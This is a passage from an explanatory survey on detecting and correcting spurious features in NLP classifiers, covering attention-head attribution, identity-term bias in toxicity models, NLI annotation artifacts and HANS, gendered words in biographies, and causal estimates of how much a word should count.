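The same method also found natural patterns. A BERT model associated "because he's" with negative reviews in Movies and "in its" with positive ones in SST-2. "This film" is an especially good candidate for a spurious feature, because a BERT model trained on Movies associated it with negative reviews, while a related model, SBERT, trained on SST-2 associated it with positive ones. Both datasets contain film reviews, so the phrase itself is unlikely to indicate much about sentiment.

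Other rules look at least partly genuine. An LSTM associated "was supposed to be" with negative reviews, and a reviewer who says a film was supposed to be funny probably means that it wasn't. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave this judgement to people, and asked four machine learning developers whether each rule was a "wrong reason", meaning implausible or nonsensical. The developers agreed completely on MultiRC, where one rule linked "of the world trade center" in the passage to the answer "false". For the LSTM on SST-2, their agreement was −0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low agreement to very short rules such as "n't", which is often a genuine part of a complaint.

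### Attention heads that decide early

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) looked for the parts of a model responsible for a shortcut, rather than for word patterns in the text. Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, each of which uses its own attention weights to copy information between tokens. The researchers studied GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and inserted actors' names into film reviews so that a name was associated with one label. Actors' names are a more realistic test than made-up tokens like "zeroa".

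They found heads that focus on the planted names and push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so in "Spielberg is a dull director", a signal computed at "Spielberg" cannot depend on "dull". If a later head passes that signal straight to the position where the model gives its answer, the rest of the sentence may not correct it.

Their method, *Head-based Token Attribution*, traces these early decisions back to the input tokens. The arithmetic of attention makes such tracing possible, because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. The share of its push that comes from position $j$ is

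$$c_j = a_j \,\bigl(\mathbf{u} \cdot W\mathbf{h}_j\bigr)$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight on that position, $\mathbf{h}_j$ is the vector there, $W$ is the head's learned transformation, and $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction that separates the positive label from the negative one.

Suppose a head gives a name an attention weight of 0.3 and the first token of the text a weight of 0.6, and the term in brackets is 4 for the name and 0.05 for the first token. The name contributes 1.2 and the first token 0.03, although attention alone would rank the first token higher. This matters in practice because six larger models were found to put between 64% and 80% of the last token's attention on the first token and on the last token itself (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *How Language Models Process Negation*).

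The split is by position, and the score for a position may not reflect only the word there. Earlier layers mix information from preceding words into $\mathbf{h}_j$ before a late head uses it, so a high score for a surname may be partly due to the first name.

Eshuijs and colleagues compared their method with LIME and integrated gradients. They measured how well the scores separated planted names from other tokens (the AUC used earlier for word classifiers) and how large the gap between the two groups was relative to the spread of the scores. They conclude that their method detects shortcuts effectively. They report the results only in charts, without exact values, so they are hard to compare with the precision figures for planted tokens.

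They also found that switching off these heads weakens the shortcut. This is stronger evidence that the heads help produce the shortcut than the fact that they focus on the names.

These results come from planted names, so they don't show how often the method would find a natural shortcut or raise a false alarm.

### Natural shortcuts in larger models

Zhou and colleagues offer evidence that attention in later layers can carry a shortcut nobody planted, though the models they studied were completing sentences rather than classifying texts. Models such as Llama-3.1-8B would finish "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Given a correct and an incorrect completion, the six models tested preferred the correct one for only 45% to 58% of negated prompts, close to guessing. The models did process the negation, since it almost always shifted their preference in the right direction, but attention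 in the later layers then promoted the word that usually goes with "fly".

From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers restricted attention to the first token and the current one, so these layers could no longer use information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because they come from the best layer for each model.

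However, a head can attend to a suspicious feature without affecting the model's performance, so attention alone does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a head that reliably attends to annotation text on chest X-rays, across two datasets and three architectures. Switching off that head, or several heads together, had no measurable effect on the model's performance.

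### What each method can express, and at what cost

The methods would reveal different things about the ordered pair. Cutting a text down could leave both tokens visible in their original order, even with other words between them. *DISCO* also preserves order and could in theory allow gaps, but its experiments used only consecutive words, and in that setup it would find the pair only when the tokens were adjacent. Head-based Token Attribution could give both tokens high scores and identify attention heads that can be switched off, but it would not show that the tokens' order decides the label.

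Cutting down texts takes a lot of computation and requires a suitable second dataset. If the method recalculates integrated gradients after hiding each token, with 50 steps each time, a 20-token sentence can need 1,000 gradient calculations, and a film review far more. *DISCO* avoids testing every possible phrase by considering only frequent ones. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it does need the training texts and someone to read up to 154 rules. Head-based attribution requires full access to the model, and someone has to identify the relevant heads first. Eshuijs and colleagues identified them using names they had planted themselves, and heads found that way may not be the ones that carry an unknown shortcut.

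None of the three can express a rule such as "most words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise", which many different word sequences satisfy. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model write candidate rules of this kind.

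## Identity words, gendered words and negation: candidates from domain knowledge

People can suspect a feature without seeing any explanation of a model's predictions, sometimes before the model exists. Someone who knows how crowd workers wrote a dataset can guess which habits they fell into. A linguist can guess which rules of thumb about sentence structure would usually give the right answer. The law, or an organisation's view of fairness, can rule out a feature however well it predicts the label. Domain knowledge can also suggest features that lists of words and phrases can't express, such as word overlap.

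### Identity words in toxic comments

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues reported that early versions of their toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". They suspected words that name groups of people, so they listed 51 common identity terms by hand and counted how often these terms appeared in their training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

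| | Share of toxic comments that contain it | Share of all comments that contain it | Comments with the word that are toxic (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

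The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 9.6% of comments are toxic, as in the test set. Its values are rough for rare words, since "bisexual" appeared in only about 40 comments. "Gay" is clearly associated with toxicity in these data, but "feminist", "atheist" and "bisexual" are not. A list drawn from general knowledge is bound to include some words without a clear association.

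To test the model itself, Dixon and colleagues put every term into the same sentence templates. The harmless templates included "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and the toxic ones included "I hate all [term]". This gave 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Only the identity term changes within a template, so if the model flags one version and not another, the term is responsible. They compared the false positive rate for each term $t$ (the share of its harmless examples that the model flags) with the rate for all terms together:

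$$\text{false positive equality difference} = \sum_t \bigl|\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t\bigr|$$

The original model's total was 74.1. A single model's total over 51 terms can't exceed 51, so the published totals are presumably sums over the ten models trained in each condition. If so, a term's rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average.

They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to balance the terms that were most over-represented in toxic comments. The total fell to 52.9, or about 10 points per term, while adding 4,620 random passages left it at 77.7. This is good evidence that the imbalance in the training data caused part of the problem. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, going from 0.960 to 0.959.

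Dixon and colleagues distinguish this bias from any harm it causes. If a website deletes every comment above some score, people will find it harder to discuss being gay there. If moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones as they go, comments with the word "gay" may appear sooner than others. If they publish in batches, the bias may make no difference to the writers.

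Templates are much simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later introduced a large test set of real comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identity. But real comments about different groups also differ in other ways, so a gap between groups no longer isolates the effect of the identity word.

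### Identity words in current models

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models, all from Chinese developers, on 421 templates from a published hate-speech test suite. Each template has seven versions, one each about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each template, they took the error on one group and subtracted the average error on the other six.

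Most of the differences in false alarms between groups disappeared when the groups were compared on identical templates. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but on identical templates the excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points. Most of the model's false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups.

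Undetected abuse was a bigger problem. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Both models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, which doesn't reveal these gaps. Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps narrowed to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

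Part of the gap for women may come from the templates, because changing only the identity term changes the motive a reader infers. "Woman" is an everyday word for a person, while "trans person" singles out a group, so a threat to murder "that woman" more easily reads as a threat against one individual. That difference can't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening."

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, had GPT-5-mini label machine-written texts that people had already labelled. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed hate and false alarms, ranged from 0.754 for texts about Asian people to 0.959 for texts about Christians. The texts differed between groups, so this range doesn't show that the model reacts to the identity words.

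### How crowd workers write contradictions

In natural language inference, knowing how crowd workers wrote the data gives us reason to suspect negation. They had to write a hypothesis for each label, and they could save time by reusing a trick for every premise, such as negating part of it to write a contradiction. In an example from Gururangan and colleagues, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Another trick is to say that someone is sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.

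Word counts can reveal such patterns in one dataset, but knowing how that dataset was made helps predict which others will have them. MNLI covers many more genres than SNLI but was made in a similar way, and Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier labeled 53.9% of MNLI examples correctly, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

The procedure also suggests features that are not words. One is word overlap with the premise, since deleting part of the premise is an easy way to write a true sentence. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Another is length, since workers often made a neutral hypothesis by adding a detail or a purpose. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral.

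To estimate how much models benefit from such habits, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs by whether the hypothesis-only classifier got them right. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that this classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of the difference may arise because the second group is harder for other reasons.

More recently, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes the same habit. It reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" in its data is a contradiction, and suggests that writers negate the premise because it takes the least effort. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found a similar habit in inference data written by physicians, who contradicted a premise either by negating it or by asserting that the patient was in good health.

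A list of negation words would miss those healthy patients, and one common list would miss much more because it leaves out "not". *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) divides MNLI by label and by whether the text contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". This would put the contradiction about the bamboo sticks among the examples without negation. Researchers can use such groups to report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The smallest group, entailments with one of the four words, has only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

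Deleting the suspicious examples doesn't necessarily help. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, and a model can learn that pattern instead.

### Three guesses about syntax

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used linguistics to name three shortcuts that an inference model might learn. With each shortcut, the model predicts that the premise entails a certain kind of hypothesis. The last two columns count the MNLI training pairs that support and contradict each shortcut. Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap.

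| The premise is assumed to entail | Example where this is wrong | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken sequence of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

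The counts were one reason to expect these shortcuts. Even the 261 exceptions to the first rule may do little to stop a model from learning it, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could treat that negation as a sign of contradiction. The other reason was the design of the models, some of which ignore word order entirely.

McCoy and colleagues built the HANS test set, which earlier sections used as a source of difficult examples, from these three guesses. For each rule, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in any combination. They also required each verb to appear at least 50 times in MNLI in every relevant construction, so that a model couldn't fail merely because a verb was unfamiliar.

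BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, where guessing would score 50%, it scored between 95% and 99% on examples where the rules give the right answer. The table shows its accuracy on examples where the rules fail, along with later results.

| Accuracy where the rule fails (%) | Any words | Unbroken sequence | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2019 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| BERT, average of three runs, 2026 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
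| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, 2024 | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 100 | 74 | 80 |

The second row comes from Ravuru and Srivastava. Their results on the first rule had a standard deviation of 9.8 points across three runs, so the result from a single trained model is only a rough estimate.

The pairs are also hard for people. Crowd workers scored 76% overall, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of the participants for failing simple control questions. But the workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs (75% and 77%), so the shortcuts probably don't explain their mistakes.

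HANS tests reliance on word overlap only indirectly, because overlap is complete in all its pairs and never changes. The results show that BERT often gives the same answer when a difference in structure should change it. A direct test would change the overlap and keep the label the same. An earlier group did this by adding "and true is true" to hypotheses, and also found signs of the shortcut. Because BERT scores well on ordinary pairs but answers "entailment" almost constantly on HANS, overlap is a very likely cause of its HANS answers.

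Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 100% on every part of HANS. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data, the results were mixed. BERT got none of the entailed passive sentences right, possibly because it had learned from the remaining templates that a passive premise means non-entailment.

The GPT-4 and LLaMA figures come from *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), in which Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested the models without worked examples. They also tested negation by adding phrases such as "and green is not red" to the ends of ordinary hypotheses, which should not change the label. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The oddness of the additions, rather than the negation, may explain some of that drop, because accuracy also fell to 67.4% when they repeatedly inserted phrases like "and true is true". Those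 insertions were longer and their positions varied, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of "not". GPT-4 is now an old model, but the 2026 study of negation described in the previous section found that several open models still often complete negated sentences wrongly.

### Biographies without "he" and "she"

Gender is a candidate for a different reason. It may predict occupation quite well, but an employer may not want a recruiting tool to use it, or may not be allowed to. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) used 397,340 online biographies to train models to infer which of 28 occupations a person had. They then repeated this after deleting the person's first name and 11 gendered words, such as "she", "his" and "mr". The list is almost the same as the preset one for surgeons and physicians in an earlier section.

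They first confirmed that the models relied on the listed words. They removed first names from the test biographies, swapped the other listed words for those of the opposite gender, and counted how many predictions changed. The table gives the results for three models. The last two columns show the correlation across occupations between the gender gap and the share of women, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

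| | Predictions changed by the swap | Correlation, listed words present | Correlation, listed words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word presence | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The gender gap is the difference between the percentage of women and the percentage of men in an occupation that the model classifies correctly. For example, 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data were women. With the listed words present, the simplest model recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones. The women it recognised were therefore 0.146 × 0.545 = 8.0% of all surgeons, and the men were 0.854 × 0.71 = 60.6%, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised. A recruiter who used the model would see a smaller share of women than there actually was among the surgeons.

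Deleting the listed words made the gaps smaller and left overall accuracy about the same, but some occupations still had very large gaps. The correlations show that the remaining gaps tended to favour whichever gender was already in the majority. They don't show how much the gaps shrank, because a correlation can stay high even when every gap is halved.

One explanation is that other words reveal gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a model to predict gender from the edited biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and it reached an accuracy of up to 68.2%. The words it attended to most included "women", "husband" and "mother". The occupation model also gave "women" more attention when trained without the listed words, which suggests it used the word as a substitute. Given the doubts about attention, editing these words as well would be a better test. The remaining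 gaps could also exist because men and women have different specialisms within an occupation.

A longer list would include "husband" and "mother", but so many words correlate with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues consider deleting all of them infeasible. Deleting words only from the training texts also isn't enough. The neural network trained without "she" gave the word even more attention in new biographies, probably because its ready-made word embeddings contained information about it.

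### From a named candidate to a test

All three cases test a suspicion with an experiment. With templates, the researcher controls the whole sentence and knows the right answer, but the model may behave differently on natural text. Editing real texts avoids that problem but can leave them inconsistent. For example, a biography with "he" changed to "she" may still mention a wife. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that their swap shows what the model would predict for the same text with different pronouns, not what it would predict if the person were of the other gender, because much else in the biography might then differ.

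Naming a candidate feature also makes saliency methods more useful. In the image experiments, concept activation could detect a hospital tag only after someone had supplied the tag as a concept. A person who suspects word overlap can likewise check whether the highlighted words tend to appear in both sentences. Without that idea, they would see only a list of nouns.

Domain knowledge can also settle whether a feature *ought* to count, which no experiment on a model can do. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, note that a feature may have a real effect on the label in a biased dataset, and that one may still want to set its effect on the model to zero for fairness. They would not do the same with word overlap or with negation, which is often necessary, as the first section explained.

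### What a list leaves out

A hand-written list includes only the terms people think of. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method and hope to automate the choice of terms. A list of identity words would miss the example in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), where a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. Some candidates are too odd for anyone to list in advance, such as the colons and "@" signs that affected the hate-speech classifier in an earlier section. Others, such as political themes, are too broad for a list of words. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that these themes were most strongly associated with language models' false toxicity alarms.

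One way to find words that nobody has singled out is to fill a template with many different names, as in the celebrity example, though someone still has to choose the kind of word to try. Ravuru and Srivastava recovered identity words without a list.

Lists can also include features that a particular model doesn't use. GPT-4 made no mistakes on the HANS pairs that contradict the first rule, while BERT got most of them wrong. For most of the groups in Wang and Song's templates, the identity word made no clear difference to the four models' errors. A feature that a 2019 model used therefore needs to be tested again on each later model, and the original study's templates usually make that easy to do.

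## "Kill" and "8/10": measuring how much a suspected feature should count

Deleting a suspected feature from the texts stops a classifier from relying on it, but can also throw away information that the classifier needs. Film-review classifiers rely on ratings such as "8/10", as an earlier section showed, and Bansal and Sharma give two reviews that each contain a favourable rating. The first review is negative overall, so the rating is misleading. The second is so ambiguous that the rating is a useful clue to the reviewer's opinion, and a classifier that ignored it might have to guess.

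Bansal and Sharma therefore propose estimating how much a feature changes the label, then training the classifier to give the feature that much weight. Their method starts from a list of suspected features, which can come from the top-*k* tokens of a saliency method or from domain knowledge.

### Features a classifier needs

Always deleting suspected features is hardest to justify for features like "not", which Joshi and colleagues call necessary because the label would often change without them. To estimate how often, they took a sample of 20 examples, used a language model to replace the feature with something else that fitted, and labelled the results themselves. The estimated probability of necessity was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation.

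Besides coming from a small sample, the 0.7 for overlap may show that the shared words matter, rather than the overlap itself. For example, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap, but it also changes who paid. Replacing the first "The" with "An" also reduces the overlap, and the label stays the same.

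A training experiment gives better evidence that overlap differs from punctuation. Joshi and colleagues trained a model only on inference pairs with high overlap, with equal numbers of each label, and tested it on pairs with low overlap. It did poorly, especially on entailments, although overlap had not predicted the label in training. When they did the same with a planted "!!", performance hardly differed between pairs with and without it. Their explanation is that the two kinds of entailment need different knowledge, and balancing the labels does not teach a model either kind. A high-overlap pair may require knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

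Necessary features are also harder to test, because removing a word like "not" should often change the prediction. A tester instead needs texts that share the feature but have different labels, and such texts will differ in other ways too. One model got 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs right on HANS, the test set built to expose reliance on overlap, but 93.6% on non-entailed MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words came from the premise. Unfamiliar grammar probably explains part of its lower accuracy on HANS.

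### The average treatment effect

Bansal and Sharma assume that a writer's intent $C$ shapes the whole text $Z$. They split the text into the suspected feature $T$, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and everything else, $X$. Annotators then read the whole text and choose the label $Y$:

$$C \rightarrow Z = (X, T) \rightarrow Y$$

An angry writer is more likely to use "kill" and also more likely to use other violent words. The intent is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause that makes "kill" go with toxic labels even where the other words are responsible. The quantity of interest is the *average treatment effect*, the average change in the label from adding the feature while the rest of the text stays the same:

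$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}_X\bigl[\,Y(X,1) - Y(X,0)\,\bigr]$$

where $Y(X,1)$ is the label the text would get with the feature and $Y(X,0)$ the label without it. Nobody sees both labels for the same text, so the effect has to be estimated.

An invented set of 1,000 comments shows the difficulty.

| Rest of the comment | With "kill" | Of these, toxic | Without "kill" | Of these, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
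| Violent | 200 | 140 (70%) | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| Calm | 10 | 3 (30%) | 490 | 98 (20%) |

The word adds 10 percentage points in both rows, so its average effect is 10 points. Across all comments, 68% of those with "kill" are toxic, compared with 35% of those without it. This 33-point difference overstates the word's effect because most comments with "kill" are violent anyway.

The simplest estimate, which Bansal and Sharma call *direct*, comes from training a model $g$ to predict the label, running it on every text with and without the word, and averaging the difference. This estimate would be correct if the model's predictions were correct. However, only 10 of the 1,000 comments are calm and contain "kill", so a model can be accurate overall without learning how to treat them. Suppose it predicts a 70% chance of toxicity for every comment with "kill" and is right about the rest. Adding "kill"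 then raises its prediction by 10 points in violent comments and 50 in calm ones. The direct estimate is the average, 30 points, which is three times the true effect.

### Weighting the rare comments more heavily

Statisticians often correct for confounding with the *propensity* $p(X)$, the probability that a text with the remaining words $X$ contains the feature. In the example it is 0.4 for violent comments and 0.02 for calm ones. Each text gets a weight, and the weighted labels average out to the effect:

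$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha(Z_i)\,Y_i, \qquad \alpha(Z) = \frac{T}{p(X)} - \frac{1-T}{1-p(X)}$$

A comment with "kill" has a weight of 2.5 if it is violent and 50 if it is calm. A comment without the word has a weight of −1.67 if it is violent and −1.02 if it is calm. The weights of the toxic comments add up to 350 + 150 − 300 − 100 = 100, and dividing by the 1,000 comments gives the correct 10 percentage points.

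The 150 comes from only three comments, so the estimate is sensitive to small changes. If five of the ten calm comments with "kill" had been toxic instead of three, the estimate would be 20 points. If a model put the propensity at 1% instead of 2%, the estimate would be 25 points.

The method needs *overlap*, meaning that any given context could occur with or without the feature. Real texts can violate this much more severely. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) discusses attributes such as politeness, which the text itself determines. Given all the words of an email, the probability that it is polite is either 0 or 1, and the formula then divides by zero. Leaving a single word out of the context helps, but the neighbouring words may still reveal it.

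Bansal and Sharma instead use an estimator from *RieszNet and ForestRiesz* by Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2021). It is named after the Riesz representation theorem, which guarantees that suitable weights exist. A neural network learns the weights directly, without estimating a propensity, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\alpha(Z)^2 - 2\bigl(\alpha(X,1) - \alpha(X,0)\bigr)\bigr]$$

For the weight $a$ of a calm comment with "kill", this comes to $0.02a^2 - 2a$, which is smallest at $a = 50$. So with unlimited data, the network would learn the same weights as before. With limited data, this method tends to be more stable because training penalises errors in the weight itself, whereas dividing by a small probability turns a tiny error in that probability into a large error in the weight.

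The final estimate uses these weights to correct the direct one:

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[g(X_i,1) - g(X_i,0)\bigr] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha(Z_i)\bigl(Y_i - g(Z_i)\bigr)$$

In the example, the model is wrong only about the ten calm comments with "kill", where it predicts 70% and the true share is 30%. The correction is 10 × 50 × (−0.4) / 1,000, or −20 points, which lowers the estimate from 30 to the correct 10. Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust, because it is right on average if either the model or the weights are right.

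The weights that the network learned for "kill" in real comments look plausible but rough. Two comments with other violent language got 1.7 and 1.9, while two with a supposedly non-violent context got 6.1, but one of the latter is about a desire to kill people in the name of Islamic State. Two comments without the word got −0.56 and −0.82, although the exact formula never gives such a comment a weight between −1 and 0.

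### How accurate are the estimates?

To test the estimators against a known answer, Bansal and Sharma put the word "Treated" or "Untreated" at the start of comments from Civil Comments, a dataset drawn from news sites. They chose the word based on how toxic a partly trained classifier scored the comment, except in a fixed share of cases, which they call the overlap. Then they resampled the labels so that "Treated" had a chosen effect. The table gives the errors of BERT-based estimates in percentage points. Each cell lists the errors for 1%, 5% and 10% overlap, in that order.

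| True effect | Direct | Propensity | Riesz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8.4, 1.8, 1.1 | 8.5, 9.8, 6.0 | 2.7, 2.6, 0.9 |
| 30 points | 22.1, 4.4, 4.7 | 29.0, 23.6, 9.6 | 0.6, 2.9, 2.6 |
| 50 points | 20.4, 17.4, 11.6 | 47.3, 31.4, 13.2 | 1.4, 1.5, 0.1 |

The Riesz estimator clearly does best, and propensity weighting is usually worse than making no correction. With DistilBERT, a smaller model, the Riesz estimates were also good at 5% and 10% overlap. At 1% overlap, they were off by about 16 points for the two larger effects, hardly better than the direct estimates.

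The table probably makes single estimates look more accurate than they are. Bansal and Sharma describe the figures as mean absolute errors over three runs, but they report the 0.6 with a standard error of 5.3. Three absolute errors that average 0.6 can't vary enough to produce a standard error that large. The figures are presumably errors of the average over the runs, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. A single run could therefore easily be several points off.

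Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent*, object that this test creates more overlap than real text has. They put "artichoke" at the start of film reviews without arranging any overlap, and their version of the Riesz method was off by 10% to 22% of the true effect. But the estimates depended heavily on the network's design. With a more complex prediction layer, a true effect of 50 points was estimated at 3. The same model, applied to Civil Comments without retuning, exaggerated effects by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

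They also studied a natural word, "love". Reviews containing it are 18.4 points more likely to be positive, but its estimated effect was only 2.9 points. A small effect is believable because many of the reviews use the word to describe a plot in which somebody falls in love. But they tested the word by adding it to the very beginning of a review, which shows little about its effect in a sentence like "I love this film".

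### "Guys" and "gay"

Bansal and Sharma then estimated the effects of eight words in Civil Comments, with toxic and non-toxic comments in equal numbers.

| | Comments with the word that are labelled toxic | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 66% | 22.3 |
| racist | 75% | 14.6 |
| black | 69% | 12.9 |
| white | 67% | 9.9 |
| hate | 68% | 5.8 |
| you're | 58% | 2.0 |
| president | 55% | 0.2 |
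| guys | 58% | 0.1 |

Annotators labelled 58% of the comments containing "guys" toxic, more than the average of 50%. A count alone would therefore leave the word under suspicion, but based on the estimate, the other words in those comments account for the difference.

"Gay" has the largest effect, larger even than "racist". Bansal and Sharma suggest this may indicate annotator bias, since the word should have no effect on toxicity. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020), Khani and Liang report biased labels in a different dataset, of Wikipedia comments, where annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

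That comment could also be a taunt aimed at a particular user, in which case the label is right. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that "That's so gay" is arguably more toxic than "That's so straight", because people use only the first as an insult. The 22 points may therefore come from both prejudiced and accurate labels, and the estimator may also have overestimated the effect.

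Even a perfect estimate measures only how the word affects the annotators' labels, not how much the word *ought* to count, so it reflects any prejudice they have. A classifier trained to match it would treat "gay" as worse than "racist". Someone has to decide beforehand whether the classifier should reproduce the labels. If it shouldn't, the user can enforce an effect of zero instead.

Ignoring identity words can make a classifier fairer to harmless comments that mention them but worse at catching abuse. Khani and Liang trained a toxicity classifier on 500 comments that each contained one of 17 identity terms, and replaced the terms with a placeholder. Overall accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.0%, but for comments that had contained "gay", it rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments and fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Garg and colleagues tried a compromise. They penalised a model for changing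 its output when an identity word was swapped only in comments that annotators had labelled non-toxic, which are less likely to include insults like "That's so gay".

Khani and Liang also prove that deletion can hurt even when the deleted feature contains no extra information. Suppose the right answer is $2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the suspected feature is $s = z_1 + 2z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s$ is 1 and the answer is 2. Without $s$, training that prefers small weights gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of 0. With $s$, it gives $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, which adds up to the right formula. If $s$ were $z_1 - 2z_2$ instead, using it would make the model worse than deleting it. Whether deletion helps can therefore depend on parts of the problem that the training data don't cover.

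### Enforcing the effect on film reviews

To enforce an estimated effect, Bansal and Sharma copy training texts, add or remove the feature, and change some of the labels. If the effect $\tau$ is positive and they add the feature to texts that lacked it, positive texts stay positive. A random share of the negative ones becomes positive:

$$\text{share changed} = \frac{\tau}{P(Y=0 \mid T=0)}$$

This raises the proportion of positive labels by exactly $\tau$. The new texts count a tenth as much as the original ones in training.

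The film-review experiment used reviews with low ratings (2, 3 or 4) or high ratings (7, 8 or 9), deleting the low ratings and replacing the high ones with a special word. The rating agreed with the label in 90% of the reviews. The direct estimate of the rating's effect was 71.9 points, and the Riesz estimate was 52.5. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy, including on the two groups where the rating disagrees with the label. The last column averages the accuracy on those two groups and the two where the rating agrees with the label.

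| | Negative review, high rating | Positive review, low rating | All reviews | Average of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.8 | 20.8 | 89.0 | 56.3 |
| Rating deleted | 79.4 | 69.3 | 78.7 | 76.8 |
| Effect set to zero | 33.3 | 46.8 | 89.3 | 68.0 |
| Estimated effect | 15.3 | 43.3 | 89.4 | 63.4 |

Deleting the rating lowers total accuracy by ten points but greatly improves accuracy on reviews where the rating is misleading. Which matters more depends on whether ratings are just as reliable in the reviews the classifier will be used on. Enforcing the estimated effect preserves total accuracy and raises the group average by seven points, but the classifier still gets only 15% of the negative reviews with a high rating right. None of the classifiers beats the total accuracy that a rule using only the rating would have, about 90%, though they all beat its group average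 of 50%.

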